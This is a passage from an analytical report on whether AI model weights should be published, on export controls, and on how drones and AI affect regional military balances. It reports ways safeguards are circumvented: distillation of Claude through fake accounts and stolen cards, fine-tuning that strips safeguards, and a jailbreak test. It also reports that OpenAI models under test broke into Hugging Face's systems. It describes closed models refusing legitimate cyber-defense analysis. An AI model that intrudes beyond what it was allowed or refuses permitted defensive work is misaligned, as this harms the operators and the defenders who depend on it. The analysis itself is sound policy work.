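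Controls also create evidence. When a buyer must declare who will use a product, a false declaration is an offense that prosecutors can prove with documents. The company that diverted European anti-jamming modules to Myanmar's army, for example, had signed such a declaration. The Moscow briefings are even more explicit. Such evidence is useful only if a government acts on it, and nobody had sanctioned Telefly by the end of November 2026.

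### Diversion, substitutes and dependence

Russia has kept raising its drone output despite more than four years of Western export controls. Chinese suppliers have replaced many Western ones, and Western chips still arrive through third countries. Russia might have built more drones without the controls, but they have not stopped it from fighting a drone war.

Export controls also encourage buyers to find or make substitutes. Ukraine's new circuit-board workshops will probably outlast the shortage that made them worthwhile, and each part Ukraine makes at home reduces China's influence over the country. China may accept that loss of influence while its parts remain the cheapest. The risk that buyers will switch is greater for American models, because a free Chinese substitute is already close in quality and a government that loses access can download it the same day.

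The June order did the most damage to allies' confidence that they could rely on access to American models. It cut off allied governments and businesses to deal with a safety problem in two Anthropic models, and access was restored less than three weeks later. Washington could have obtained much of the same protection by asking Anthropic to fix the safeguards first, or by exempting allies from the start. An ally that has lost access once has good reason to keep a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers, even if it would prefer an American one.

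Export controls are most promising for goods that few companies make and that buyers need a steady supply of, such as jet engines and data center chips. They work less well for Nvidia Jetson modules and camera drones, which millions of civilians buy. Controls on model weights have to apply before the weights are published.

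## Whether to release model weights openly

Nobody can take back a model's weights after publication, so the most important decision comes earlier, and a company usually makes it. A developer with a powerful new model has roughly four options:

- keep it closed
- give selected defenders early access, then publish the weights
- publish the weights at once with safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests
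- publish them with almost no safeguards.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares these options mathematically. It starts from the premise that keeping a model closed delays only people who cannot get something equally good elsewhere.

### What release adds to each group

Suppose an AI model would give a group a certain amount of extra ability, *q*. If the developer publishes the weights, the group has *q* immediately. If not, the group looks for a substitute, such as a foreign model, a stolen copy or an account bought through a middleman. Commey assumes that the group is equally likely to find one in any month, however long it has already searched. If it finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, its average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λt). Release makes a difference only if the group would still have had no substitute, so

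**expected ability that release adds at time *t* = *q* × e^(−λt)**

In Commey's example, sophisticated attackers, such as states and organized criminals, find substitutes at a rate of 0.95. Defenders, meaning the many separate people and organizations that protect computer systems, do so at 0.70. Opportunistic attackers rarely look for a substitute, so their rate is close to zero.

| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Added after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
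|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (λ = 0.95) | 1.05 years | 0.39*q* | 0.15*q* | 0.06*q* |
| Slower (λ = 0.70) | 1.43 years | 0.50*q* | 0.25*q* | 0.12*q* |
| No other route (λ = 0) | never finds one | *q* | *q* | *q* |

Releasing the weights therefore gives the least added benefit to the groups best at getting around restrictions. The rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

### Rich and poor armies

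Commey writes about attackers and defenders in general, mostly in computer security, so applying the equation to armies takes some guesswork about which army belongs in which group. A large state that the developer refuses to serve has spies, laboratories and money, so it would probably find substitutes quickly. A poor state would probably take longer, and an isolated militia may find none. An army that already uses the closed model would gain almost nothing from the release of its weights.

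If the model is equally useful to all three, after a year without release the large state has an expected ability of 0.61*q*, the poor state 0.50*q* and the militia nothing. With release, each has *q*. This closes the gaps between them, but also raises their combined ability from about 1.1*q* to 3*q*. People who live near the militia may care more about that increase than about the closed gaps.

In practice, a rich army usually gets more out of the same model because it has more chips, data and engineers, so its *q* in the equation would be larger. Release then narrows the gap at one year only if the poor state gets at least 78 percent as much use from the model as the large state does (e^(−0.25) = 0.78). For the militia, the threshold is 39 percent. Below these thresholds, release widens the gap, as free drone-guidance software may have done in Ukraine.

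Commey also compares open weights with cheap drones, which helped Ukraine until both sides had them. The comparison has limits because anyone can copy weights at almost no cost, while an army has to keep building, flying and repairing drones.

### Marginal risk

The equation assumes that each group searches independently. In practice, one foreign release can give everyone a substitute on the same day, and a second model of the same quality then adds very little, whoever publishes it.

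*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) defines marginal risk as the risk a model adds to those that already exist without it. By this standard, the first release at each new level of ability matters most. An American company that publishes a model weaker than Kimi K3 gives foreign armies little they could not already download.

The argument has a weakness. Each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one, so a series of releases can add a lot of risk even if no single decision looks dangerous. It is also hard to agree on the baseline. In 2024, *Geopolitical Considerations*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, described the marginal effect of open models on rival countries' military research as "unknown". The evidence since then includes more cases of military use, but no measurement of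 how much difference open weights made.

The equation leaves out other things that matter in war. It treats a group as having either an adequate substitute or none, so it can't account for an AI model that can translate intercepted messages but can't write guidance software. The basic version also assumes that a group can use published weights immediately, however much hardware they need. And the equation doesn't include how enemies react to each other.

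Commey's fuller calculation adds the benefits of open models, casual misuse and the drawback of being unable to recall released weights. With the starting values, early access for about 1.7 years did slightly better than open weights with safeguards. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards did best in 43.6 percent of them, early access in 31.3 percent, closed access in 18.3 percent and open weights without safeguards in 6.8 percent. When Commey let the assumptions vary more widely, closed access did best in 32.3 percent, almost level with open weights with safeguards. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities that a policy is best, so they cannot settle the question. Closed access does best when many casual attackers would misuse the model and determined ones are slow to find substitutes, while open weights with safeguards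 do best when many independent defenders can use the model.

### The case for publishing

The main military argument for open weights is independence from suppliers. James Marks, a retired US Army general, argues in Fortune that no commander would accept a weapon or communications network that depends on a single supplier (Marks 2026, *There’s a strategic risk hidden inside closed AI systems*). According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a government that runs OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss on an isolated network has no usage policy to negotiate. The US government worries about depending even on domestic suppliers. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told agencies to prevent vendors from unilaterally disabling or materially changing mission systems. A small state has more reason to worry because it has less influence over the company and the company's government.

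Another argument is that outsiders can inspect an open model. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the technology companies that defended open weights in July said that a few closed models would create single points of failure that nobody outside could examine. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* notes that US Army smartphones, Navy warships and missile-warning satellites already run on systems derived from Linux, a free operating system whose source code anyone can inspect. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can read a file of weights the way programmers read source code. But testers can question their own copy of a model as often as they like, and they know the supplier has not changed it since the last test.

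Such tests can find problems that matter to an army. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* reports that the security firm CrowdStrike found DeepSeek-R1 up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request touched on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Taiwan's armed forces would want to know that before using the model.

Safeguards on closed models can also block legitimate cyber defense. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the site that hosts open models. Its staff had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* reports that Claude Opus and Fable refused much of this work because their safeguards treated studying an attack like launching one. Hugging Face finished the job with a version of GLM-5.2,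 a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. This was a single incident, and nobody ran a controlled comparison. But a poor country's cyber defenders could easily have the same problem, and they are less likely to know someone at the AI company who can lift the restriction.

GovAI warns that the best models a military can field may be Chinese, since the leading American ones are closed. An article in War on the Rocks concludes that Washington should therefore treat American open models as a defense asset. This is a good argument for publishing American models, at least up to the level Chinese companies have already reached, but it does not justify being the first to publish something more dangerous.

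### The case against

Publication also makes safeguards much weaker. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that anyone with the weights can fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards at little cost. Users can also weaken them by accident while training a model for something else, and standard tests often miss the change. An army that fine-tunes a model on its own reports could weaken the safeguards without noticing.

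The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. Anthropic could not have discovered the Yemeni missile team if the team had used only a local model. Yet users do not always choose the more private option. NTIA observed in 2024 that hackers working for foreign states had used closed models even though open ones were available.

The objection most relevant to poorer forces is that open weights give expertise to groups that lacked it. Anthropic argues that much of people's protection from being found and targeted comes from the cost of the analysts needed to do it. The necessary data is often online or for sale, but until recently only a well-staffed intelligence service could go through it all. A model makes that work cheap for a militia and lets a large state use data it never had enough analysts to read. Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits from this argument, but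 it concedes that open weights have many advantages and that shortages of material will still hold small groups back.

Some defense planners see no good response to very wide access to AI models. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) considers civil defense, safeguards and stronger measures against proliferation, and finds none satisfactory. Safeguards are brittle, open models are not far behind closed ones, and the United States cannot control what other countries release.

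### Targeting and personal data

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker argue in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that both sides of this debate have focused on the wrong danger. Policy on AI and weapons has mostly addressed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where the harm is still hypothetical, while armed forces already use AI for surveillance and for choosing targets. They cite Israeli systems such as Lavender, which used personal data and, they say, contributed to a large civilian death toll in Gaza. These systems were not general-purpose models, but Khlaaf and colleagues regard them as a precedent for how armies will use general-purpose models.

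Khlaaf and colleagues think limits on publishing weights would do little about this. Attackers can extract training data from a closed model, or copy its behavior, by asking it enough questions. Rules based on the amount of computing used in training also miss small models built for a single military purpose. Developers train commercial models on text and images that include personal information about millions of people, which could help an army decide whom to watch or attack. The researchers therefore want developers to remove personal data from training sets, and suggest that military AI may have to be kept separate from commercial models.

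They were right that targeting deserved more attention, as the Malian surveillance platform and the Chinese software for striking Taiwan's air defenses later showed. The evidence for their remedy is weaker. In Anthropic's test of locating people from a week of tweets, the researchers checked whether the models had memorized the users by giving them only each user's pseudonym. No model did better than always guessing New York.

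Most of the account holders whom a model placed close to home had named a specific place, but 17 revealed their location only through dialect, local television, sports teams and similar clues. Anthropic attributed another 23 cases mostly to luck. The models needed general knowledge of places, which no developer could remove without ruining the models for ordinary use. The test used anonymous accounts, so it doesn't show what models remember about named people. But in both this test and Mali, the person using the model supplied the personal data, so cleaning the training set would not have kept it out.

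### How armies get substitutes

The easiest substitute for a model whose weights are withheld is a foreign release. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and published its weights eleven days later. American chip export limits may have encouraged such releases. DW reports that Chinese companies, cut off from the best chips, turned to dozens of open models built on "good enough" technology. A militia can download one without stealing or developing it, though it may need a smaller version.

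Chinese developers have also distilled other companies' closed models by sending them huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. Anthropic says seven Chinese companies did this to Claude without permission, using fake accounts, stolen payment cards and resellers. The table gives Anthropic's published counts for five of them. The daily averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume the copying lasted from the start of May to the end of July.

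| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

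China's commerce ministry rejected the American accusation that Moonshot had copied US models to build Kimi K3, and argued that distillation is common in both countries (CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). Anthropic competes with these companies, but it can see its own traffic and has given a detailed account. How much the copying improved any particular model is unknown.

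Distillation matters for poorer forces because several of these companies publish their weights. A militia can download a model that benefited from a distillation campaign, even though it could not run one itself. Some of a closed model's capabilities may therefore reach everyone after a delay, without the original's safeguards, which Anthropic says do not carry over.

Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed customers' requests to Claude, so some people used it without knowing. One of these users, probably linked to the People's Liberation Army, was analyzing footage from hundreds of cameras to judge whether one person was behaving abnormally.

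Theft is mainly an option for states. The Russian hackers who stole a drone vision system's development kit worked out its design, hardware parts and suppliers, and learned of an unannounced product. Anthropic links them to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known espionage group. Few poor armies have a comparable group. However, the hackers used AI to automate much of their work, and Anthropic found criminals and lone activists running large hacking campaigns in similar ways. Theft may therefore become easier for smaller groups.

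Closed access still protects some models. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, a publicly available model, but switched to models with weaker safeguards when Fable's safeguards spoiled the results.

### Washington, Beijing and Brussels

The US government supports American open-weight models and distrusts Chinese ones. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 backed open weights, partly so that allies would build on American technology. In August 2026 the White House showed companies a plan for voluntary review of advanced models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the plan exempts open-weight models. The plan also says that nothing in it restricts open models after release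 (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

The review thus covers only models that a company can still switch off. Leaving out open models makes some sense while American ones are well behind the closed ones. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the government may review open models later if their abilities jump. But such a review would be of little use after a model's weights had been published.

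Officials have repeatedly considered acting against Chinese models. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department discussed putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would effectively have cut off American users who lacked a license. Senator Tom Cotton wrote to the commerce secretary in July about American companies' growing reliance on Chinese models (Cotton, 2026).

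By mid-October the government had not put the companies on the list and was relying on narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases (CTB with Zhou Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, 2026). A bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, targets distillation (The Cipher Brief, *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model*).

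China promotes open models abroad and regulates AI services at home. President Xi Jinping presented the country as a champion of open-source AI at a Shanghai conference in July 2026. Chinese companies that offer AI to the public must follow rules on content and data, and some must pass security assessments. As Commey points out, these rules give Beijing no power to recall copies held abroad. Forces that China opposes could therefore use its models. China slowed the trade in drones to Myanmar's resistance, but it could not restrict a model that the resistance had already downloaded.

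The European Union distinguishes less between open and closed models. Its voluntary code of practice from July 2025 advises developers of both kinds to take safety measures before release. Because nobody can monitor an open model once it is released, the code emphasizes documentation and warnings to users. Özcan and colleagues write that Mistral, the main European developer of open-weight models, had reportedly agreed to follow the code. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it has little direct effect on armies.

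None of the three governments has a settled rule for when a model is too dangerous to publish. A company in one country can still publish what a company elsewhere has withheld.

### Options between open and closed

Staged release tries to give defenders time. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, it waited 264 days to publish the largest version. Early access creates a real head start only if defenders finish putting protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out. If defenders finish at a rate of μ per year and the early-access period lasts τ years, Commey gives the chance of success as

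**μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))**

With the starting values, defenders need about five months on average (μ = 2.5) and attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 per year (λ = 0.95). A year of early access then has a 70 percent chance of working, and GPT-2's 264 days would have had a 66 percent chance. Eleven days, the length of the wait for Kimi K3's weights, gives only a 7 percent chance. If attackers are fast and defenders slow (λ = 4 and μ = 0.5), the chance can never exceed one in nine, however long early access lasts.

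How staged release affects a poorer army depends largely on whether the developer counts it as a defender. Ukraine might well get early access to an American model, while Myanmar's resistance almost certainly would not. Staged release could therefore widen the gap between weak forces with powerful backers and those without them.

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that tests can show that a system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. Before publishing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it as an attacker might and tested the result. On a test of practical biology knowledge, the larger version scored 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's best closed models, according to Zhang, and other leading open models did about as well. Opponents of release can point out that the model was nearly as capable as a closed one that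 its developer could monitor, while supporters can point out that it added little to what people could already download.

Most tests cover biological and similar weapons or hacking, so a model could pass them all and still be good at guiding drones. Testers also need to decide which attackers they are worried about. Zhang proposes describing each possible attacker by skill, subject knowledge, organization, infrastructure, money and time. This would make a great difference for conventional weapons, because a model that adds nothing to a state missile program might be of real help to a team of five.

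Governments could make passing such tests a condition of selling a model in their market, as Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests. This would give Chinese companies that want American customers a reason to add safeguards, but it would not stop a foreign army from running a model that failed them.

Safeguards in open-weight models vary widely. In one jailbreaking test, a DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models (TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026)). An army with a competent engineer can remove even good safeguards. They may still deter casual users, and they are worth having if that benefit outweighs the nuisance to legitimate users. Commey assumes they prevent 62 percent of casual misuse and make the model 13 percent less useful to defenders,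 but both numbers are guesses.

Filtering the training data looks more durable, because fine-tuning cannot simply restore what a model never learned. It suits subjects that a developer can separate from the rest, such as a particular class of poison. Drone guidance is hard to separate because it uses the same mathematics and programming as a delivery drone or a car's cruise control. Anthropic's research on distillation also gives some reason to doubt filtering. Models trained on Claude's answers became more capable of dangerous biological and hacking tasks even when the answers contained little about those subjects, apparently because general reasoning carried over. An army can also supply the missing material itself, by fine-tuning the model or giving it a manual.

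A developer can also give the weights to a particular government without publishing them. Commey suggests something similar for the operators of power grids and other critical systems. The government's army would get a model that works offline and that the supplier could not simply switch off. Companies might refuse, though, for fear that the weights would be stolen in a war zone. This option could suit Ukraine or Taiwan, but it would not help an armed group that no company will supply. Such a group would go on using whatever it could download.

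## Effects on regional stability

A narrower gap between two militaries changes what each side expects to gain or lose by fighting. This can make a government more cautious or more willing to attack, so a narrower gap does not by itself make war less likely.

### Deterrence and temptation

Drones could deter a strong state from attacking a weaker one by giving the weaker state a way to hurt it in return. Houthi attacks on Saudi and Emirati territory helped push both countries toward the 2022 truce, although this was a case of winding down a war rather than preventing one. Deterrence also requires the stronger side to know in advance what the weaker side can do. Small drones are easy to hide in a warehouse, so they are better suited to surprise attacks than to deterrence.

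The threat of surprise drone attacks can make a crisis more dangerous. After Ukraine's drone strike on distant Russian air bases in June 2025, any government that parks expensive aircraft in the open has reason to fear a surprise attack by a neighbor, and so to consider striking first. If a drone advantage lasts only months, the side that has it may also want to strike before the enemy catches up.

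Drones also make it easier for outsiders to join a war. *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* (Schwartz, Chin and Bartos, 2025) points out that a foreign government can give drones away more cheaply than aircraft, or fly them itself without risking its soldiers. In Sudan, where the army has been fighting the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) since April 2023, Iran and Egypt sent drones to the army despite a UN arms embargo. The United Arab Emirates supplied Chinese drones to the RSF, though it denies arming the group.

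A sponsor that hides its role may avoid retaliation, but its opponent may also blame the wrong government. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, count six outside states involved in Sudan, with Russian and American naval forces operating near each other. They note that no Cold War proxy war became a direct war between the superpowers. They attribute this to communication between the two governments, hours to make decisions, some distance between the superpowers and the forces they backed, and a shared understanding of nuclear red lines.

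AI could shorten military decision-making. According to the Institute for Economics and Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026*, the time from choosing a target to firing has fallen from about a day for cruise missiles in the 1990s to as little as five seconds for some autonomous systems. These times are for a single strike, and leaders can still take longer to decide whether to go to war. Kempkey and colleagues judge that smaller wars will probably make great-power war more likely as AI advances, but they do not estimate the size of the effect.

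### The offense-defense balance

Whether a new weapon makes attack or defense easier affects how much neighboring states fear each other. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines this balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces. If an attacker needs $3 billion of forces to beat $1 billion of defenses, the ratio is 3 and defense has the advantage. Many scholars think wars and arms races become more likely as the ratio falls, because each state has more to fear from its neighbors and more to gain by striking first.

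The balance can shift even when both sides increase their forces equally, as Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show with a simple model of an invasion. An attacker can strike at any of ten points along a front. The defender does not know which, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker packs as many as will fit into a few points. To break through, it needs more than twice the defender's strength at that point. If each point has room for one unit of troops and both sides have *D* units, where *D* is a whole number up to five, then

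**units that break through = *D* × (1 − 2 × *D*/10)**

| Units on each side | Defender's units at each point | Attacker's units that break through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

When both forces are small, the attacker exploits points the defender holds with few troops. As both forces grow, the defender eventually has enough troops everywhere. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

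Drones plausibly have the same effect as extra troops, since one drone crew can watch and hit much more ground than a squad of riflemen. If so, the model would fit both Myanmar in 2023, where attackers with thousands of drones overran isolated bases, and Ukraine in 2026, where millions of drones cover the front and Russian soldiers advance in twos and threes. But these wars differ in many other ways. For example, Myanmar's army had few good jammers in 2023.

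In long-range attacks, more missiles get through as the attack grows, even if the defender adds interceptors at the same rate. If a defender has one interceptor for each incoming missile and each interceptor works 70 percent of the time, 30 missiles get through in an attack of 100 and 300 in an attack of 1,000. The defender could reverse this only by packing the airspace around the target with interceptors, which would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought defensive drones might avoid this problem because they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn. Ukraine's interceptor drones provided some support for that idea in the spring of 2026, before Russia switched to jets.

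Cheap drones could leave cities and refineries far behind the front more exposed to attack, even if the front itself barely moves. Garfinkel and Dafoe do not say whether a shift toward offense makes war more likely, because scholars disagree about this.

*The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defense has a large advantage. When offense has a large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be short and relatively small. The states do worst in between, when they have to arm heavily to deter attack and any war is large. In this model, making attack somewhat easier harms a region where defense had a large advantage.

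### The case against a drone revolution

*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) tests three common claims about drones: that they favor the attacker, help the weaker side, and make close combat unnecessary. It finds no support for any of them in the wars in Libya and Syria or in the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh. The paper argues that since the 1960s, air warfare has depended on finding the enemy while staying hidden, because each side can usually destroy what it detects. This requires radars, jammers and trained crews, and a drone without them is an easy target.

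Drones were only part of the reason Azerbaijan won the 2020 war in Nagorno-Karabakh, though many commentators credited them with the victory. Azerbaijan was the richer side, with a military budget of $2.2 billion in 2020 compared with Armenia's $638 million, and it also had Turkish equipment and advisers. It flew old An-2 biplanes by remote control as bait for Armenian radars and attacked those that switched on, after which its Turkish-made drones could operate almost freely. Fog kept the drones out of the war's most important battle, the assault on the city of Shusha, which about 400 special forces soldiers led after a five-day march through forests and ravines.

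The study covers only drones weighing more than 600 kilograms, and its conclusions about them have held up well. Ukraine lost most of its Turkish TB2s within months, and the Houthis shot down American Reapers. Kurtz, Lacher and Tull, writing for the German think tank SWP, find that conditions in African wars rarely let combat drones give either side a major strategic advantage. Brendon Cannon reaches a similar conclusion about sub-Saharan wars in *Africa's drone wars are growing but they rarely deliver victory*, published in The African Mirror.

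Small drones are harder to fit into the theory. Myanmar's resistance militias gained the ability to bomb fortified towns without radars or an air force. The theory assumes that forces suffer serious losses when they are found, but a crew that loses a $400 drone can launch another. Davis (2025) argues in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* that cheap drones have changed warfare through their numbers. Even so, the militias' advantage faded once the army had better jammers, which fits the theory's account of a contest between hiding and finding. The theory seems better at explaining why a drone advantage fades than why it appears. Its claim about close combat still holds, since infantry has had to take the ground in every war discussed here.

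### How many states and groups use drones

Schwartz and colleagues cite 40 states and 91 non-state groups that used drones in 2023. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) and the *Global Peace Index* have newer totals.

| What the source counts | Period | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| States using drones | 2018 and 2023 | 16 and 40 | Schwartz and colleagues |
| Non-state groups that attacked with drones | 2018 and 2023 | 6 and 91 | Schwartz and colleagues |
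| Non-state groups with at least one drone attack | Five years to 2025 | 469 | ACLED |
| Armed groups with at least one drone attack | 2018–2025 | 565 | Institute for Economics and Peace |

The last two rows are running totals, while the 2023 figure appears to cover a single year, so the number of groups did not grow fivefold in two years. ACLED counted 58 groups that attacked with drones for the first time in 2025. A village militia and the Houthis each count as one group, so a country with many small militias, such as Myanmar, can greatly increase the totals.

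Most groups on these lists probably use drones only occasionally. *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis et al., 2025) reports that more than 90 percent of drone attacks by non-state groups occur in the Middle East and North Africa. In the rest of Africa the numbers are small but growing. ADF, a military magazine, counts nearly 60 insurgent drone attacks on the continent in 2025, almost three times as many as in 2024. The Egmont Institute counts 484 drone strikes of all kinds in Africa in 2024. If the two counts are comparable, insurgents carried out about 4 percent of that year's strikes, and governments and well-supplied forces such as the RSF carried out most of the rest.

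Criminal groups are also adopting armed drones. Greater Belize Media reports that ACLED recorded about 670 armed-drone events in Latin America between 2018 and August 2026, more than 72 percent of them since the start of 2025.

Egmont also cites a rare report of an armed group using AI for its drones. According to this UN report, the Islamic State's West African branch was importing spare parts and assembling drones locally, with help from offline AI tools that make the drones harder to detect and jam. An open-weight model could be one of those tools, but so could a small vision or navigation program.

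### What statistical studies have measured

Most statistical research concerns large drones operated by states. In *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?*, Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2022) examined how much terrorism the 18 countries that had armed drones experienced between 2001 and 2019. Their method, two-way fixed effects, compares each country with itself over time and accounts for worldwide changes from year to year.

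Obtaining armed drones was associated with about six fewer terrorist attacks a year, a drop of 35 percent, and 31 fewer deaths, a drop of 75 percent, according to the MIT Center for International Studies. The size of the drop depended on the statistical model, so the researchers are more confident that terrorism fell than in how much it fell. Governments may also buy drones as part of a wider campaign against terrorists, and the method cannot fully separate the drones' effect from the campaign's. If the drones did reduce terrorism, they helped governments against much weaker groups.

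Drone strikes can displace civilians as well as kill and wound them. Bertolotti, Milliff and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Impact of Drone Strikes on Civilians Using Call Detail Records*, used records of more than 12 billion calls and texts to track people's movements around 74 American drone strikes in Yemen from 2010 to 2012. They compared how far phone users within about 24 kilometers of a strike traveled before and after it. On the day of a strike, the average distance rose by 24 percent, or 6.5 kilometers. About 4,500 people, or 5 percent of those nearby, left for at least a day, and more than 1,000 were still away a month later.

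People in Yemen fled even when a strike killed no civilians, and in greater numbers than after comparable suicide bombings. The true number of displaced people was probably higher than the study found, because it left out 34 strikes in areas without phone coverage and covers only about half of the country's adults. These were occasional strikes by a foreign power, and nobody has similarly measured displacement in a town where small drones fly every day, as they do near the Ukrainian front. By April 2025, short-range drones had killed nearly 400 civilians in Ukraine and wounded more than 2,600, according to Egmont.

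*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) observes that most researchers think drones make leaders more willing to start confrontations with other states, but that far fewer have studied what happens next. Lin-Greenberg's wider research concludes that drones will make confrontations during crises more frequent, but that these are unlikely to escalate. The India-Pakistan crisis of May 2025 fits the prediction about frequency better than the one about escalation, since India gave Pakistan's drone attacks as its reason for bombing air bases.

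### Do drones prolong civil wars?

Schwartz and colleagues argue that drones make civil wars easier to start and prolong them. Cheap air power gives would-be rebels a better chance against the state. Once both sides have drones, constant surveillance makes surprise attacks difficult, and foreign sponsors keep the losing side supplied. The article supports these claims with examples from individual wars, but statistical studies of how drones affect the start or length of civil wars are hard to find.

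The claim that drones help start wars is the weaker one. Myanmar's militias took up arms months before their first reported drone attack, and most of the drones in Sudan's war arrived after the fighting began. Schwartz and colleagues also acknowledge that governments can use drones to spot a rebellion early.

Wars had become harder to end well before cheap drones spread. According to the Institute for Economics and Peace, 49 percent of wars involving a state ended in a clear victory in the 1970s, but only 9 percent did in the 2010s. The share ending in a peace agreement fell from 23 to about 4 percent. Only six armed groups attacked with drones in 2018, so drones cannot explain much of these declines, though they may be contributing to them now.

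Long wars may also lead armed groups to adopt drones. *The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption* examined 998 armed groups between 1995 and 2019 and found that ties to other groups were the strongest predictor of drone adoption. Groups that attacked more intensively were also more likely to adopt them. A group that has fought hard for years has more allies to learn from and more time to build a workshop. Drones would therefore be more common in long wars even if they had no effect on the wars' length.

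Some wars with drones ended quickly. Azerbaijan won its 2020 war with Armenia in 44 days. In early 2025, M23 rebels in the Democratic Republic of the Congo captured the cities of Goma and Bukavu within weeks, helped by Rwandan drone strikes. Schwartz and colleagues say drones can bring rapid victory when the other side has few drones or poor air defenses, so their argument that drones prolong wars applies mainly when both sides have them. If they are right, these wars last longer because drones narrow the gap between the sides and save the weaker one from defeat, and its supporters may well prefer a longer war to losing.

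In Sudan, the army had a monopoly on air strikes until the RSF obtained drones. ACLED found that drones killed at least 2,670 people there in 2025, seven times as many as the year before, although attacks rose by only 81 percent (The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026)). Each attack therefore killed nearly four times as many people on average. Worldwide, however, deaths in conflict fell from a peak of more than 309,000 in 2023 to about 181,000 in 2025 while drone attacks continued to spread, so the number of deaths evidently depends far more on which wars are being fought than on how widely drones have spread.

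A better test would use groups that gained or lost access to drones for reasons unrelated to how their war was going. China's export rules of September 2023 might make such a test possible, because they affected groups that bought Chinese drones on the open market more than groups with a state supplier. It is reasonable to think that drones lengthen some evenly matched wars, but nobody can say by how much without such a study.

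### Who gains as drones spread

Rebels can gain a lot from drones early on but have trouble keeping those gains, as in Myanmar. Poor governments have gained more lasting air power, mostly for use against people inside their own borders. African governments have signed at least 15 agreements a year to buy drones since 2020, each for several aircraft or more, according to the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa’s Armed Conflicts* (2025). During its war against Tigrayan forces from 2020 to 2022, Ethiopia obtained Turkish, Iranian and Chinese drones within months. It then used drones against a rebellion in the Amhara region, where more than 70 strikes have killed at least 669 people since 2023, according to ACLED figures cited by Egmont. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that cheap drones also made the government less willing to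 negotiate.

Countries that sell drones gain whichever side wins. Turkey's defense exports to Ethiopia rose from almost nothing to $60 million in a year, and Egmont reports that Turkey attaches no human rights conditions to its sales in Africa. ECFR's *Deadly skies* (2025) calls using such sales to win influence "drone diplomacy". Ukraine exports expertise, with specialists who have helped Gulf states defend against Iranian drones and, according to Egmont, trained rebels in Mali to use fiber-optic drones against Russian forces.

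Suppliers of parts, above all China, may have the most secure position. An importer can replace a Turkish drone with an Iranian or Chinese one, but Chinese parts are much harder to replace, and China can sell them to both sides of a war.

### What could restrain escalation

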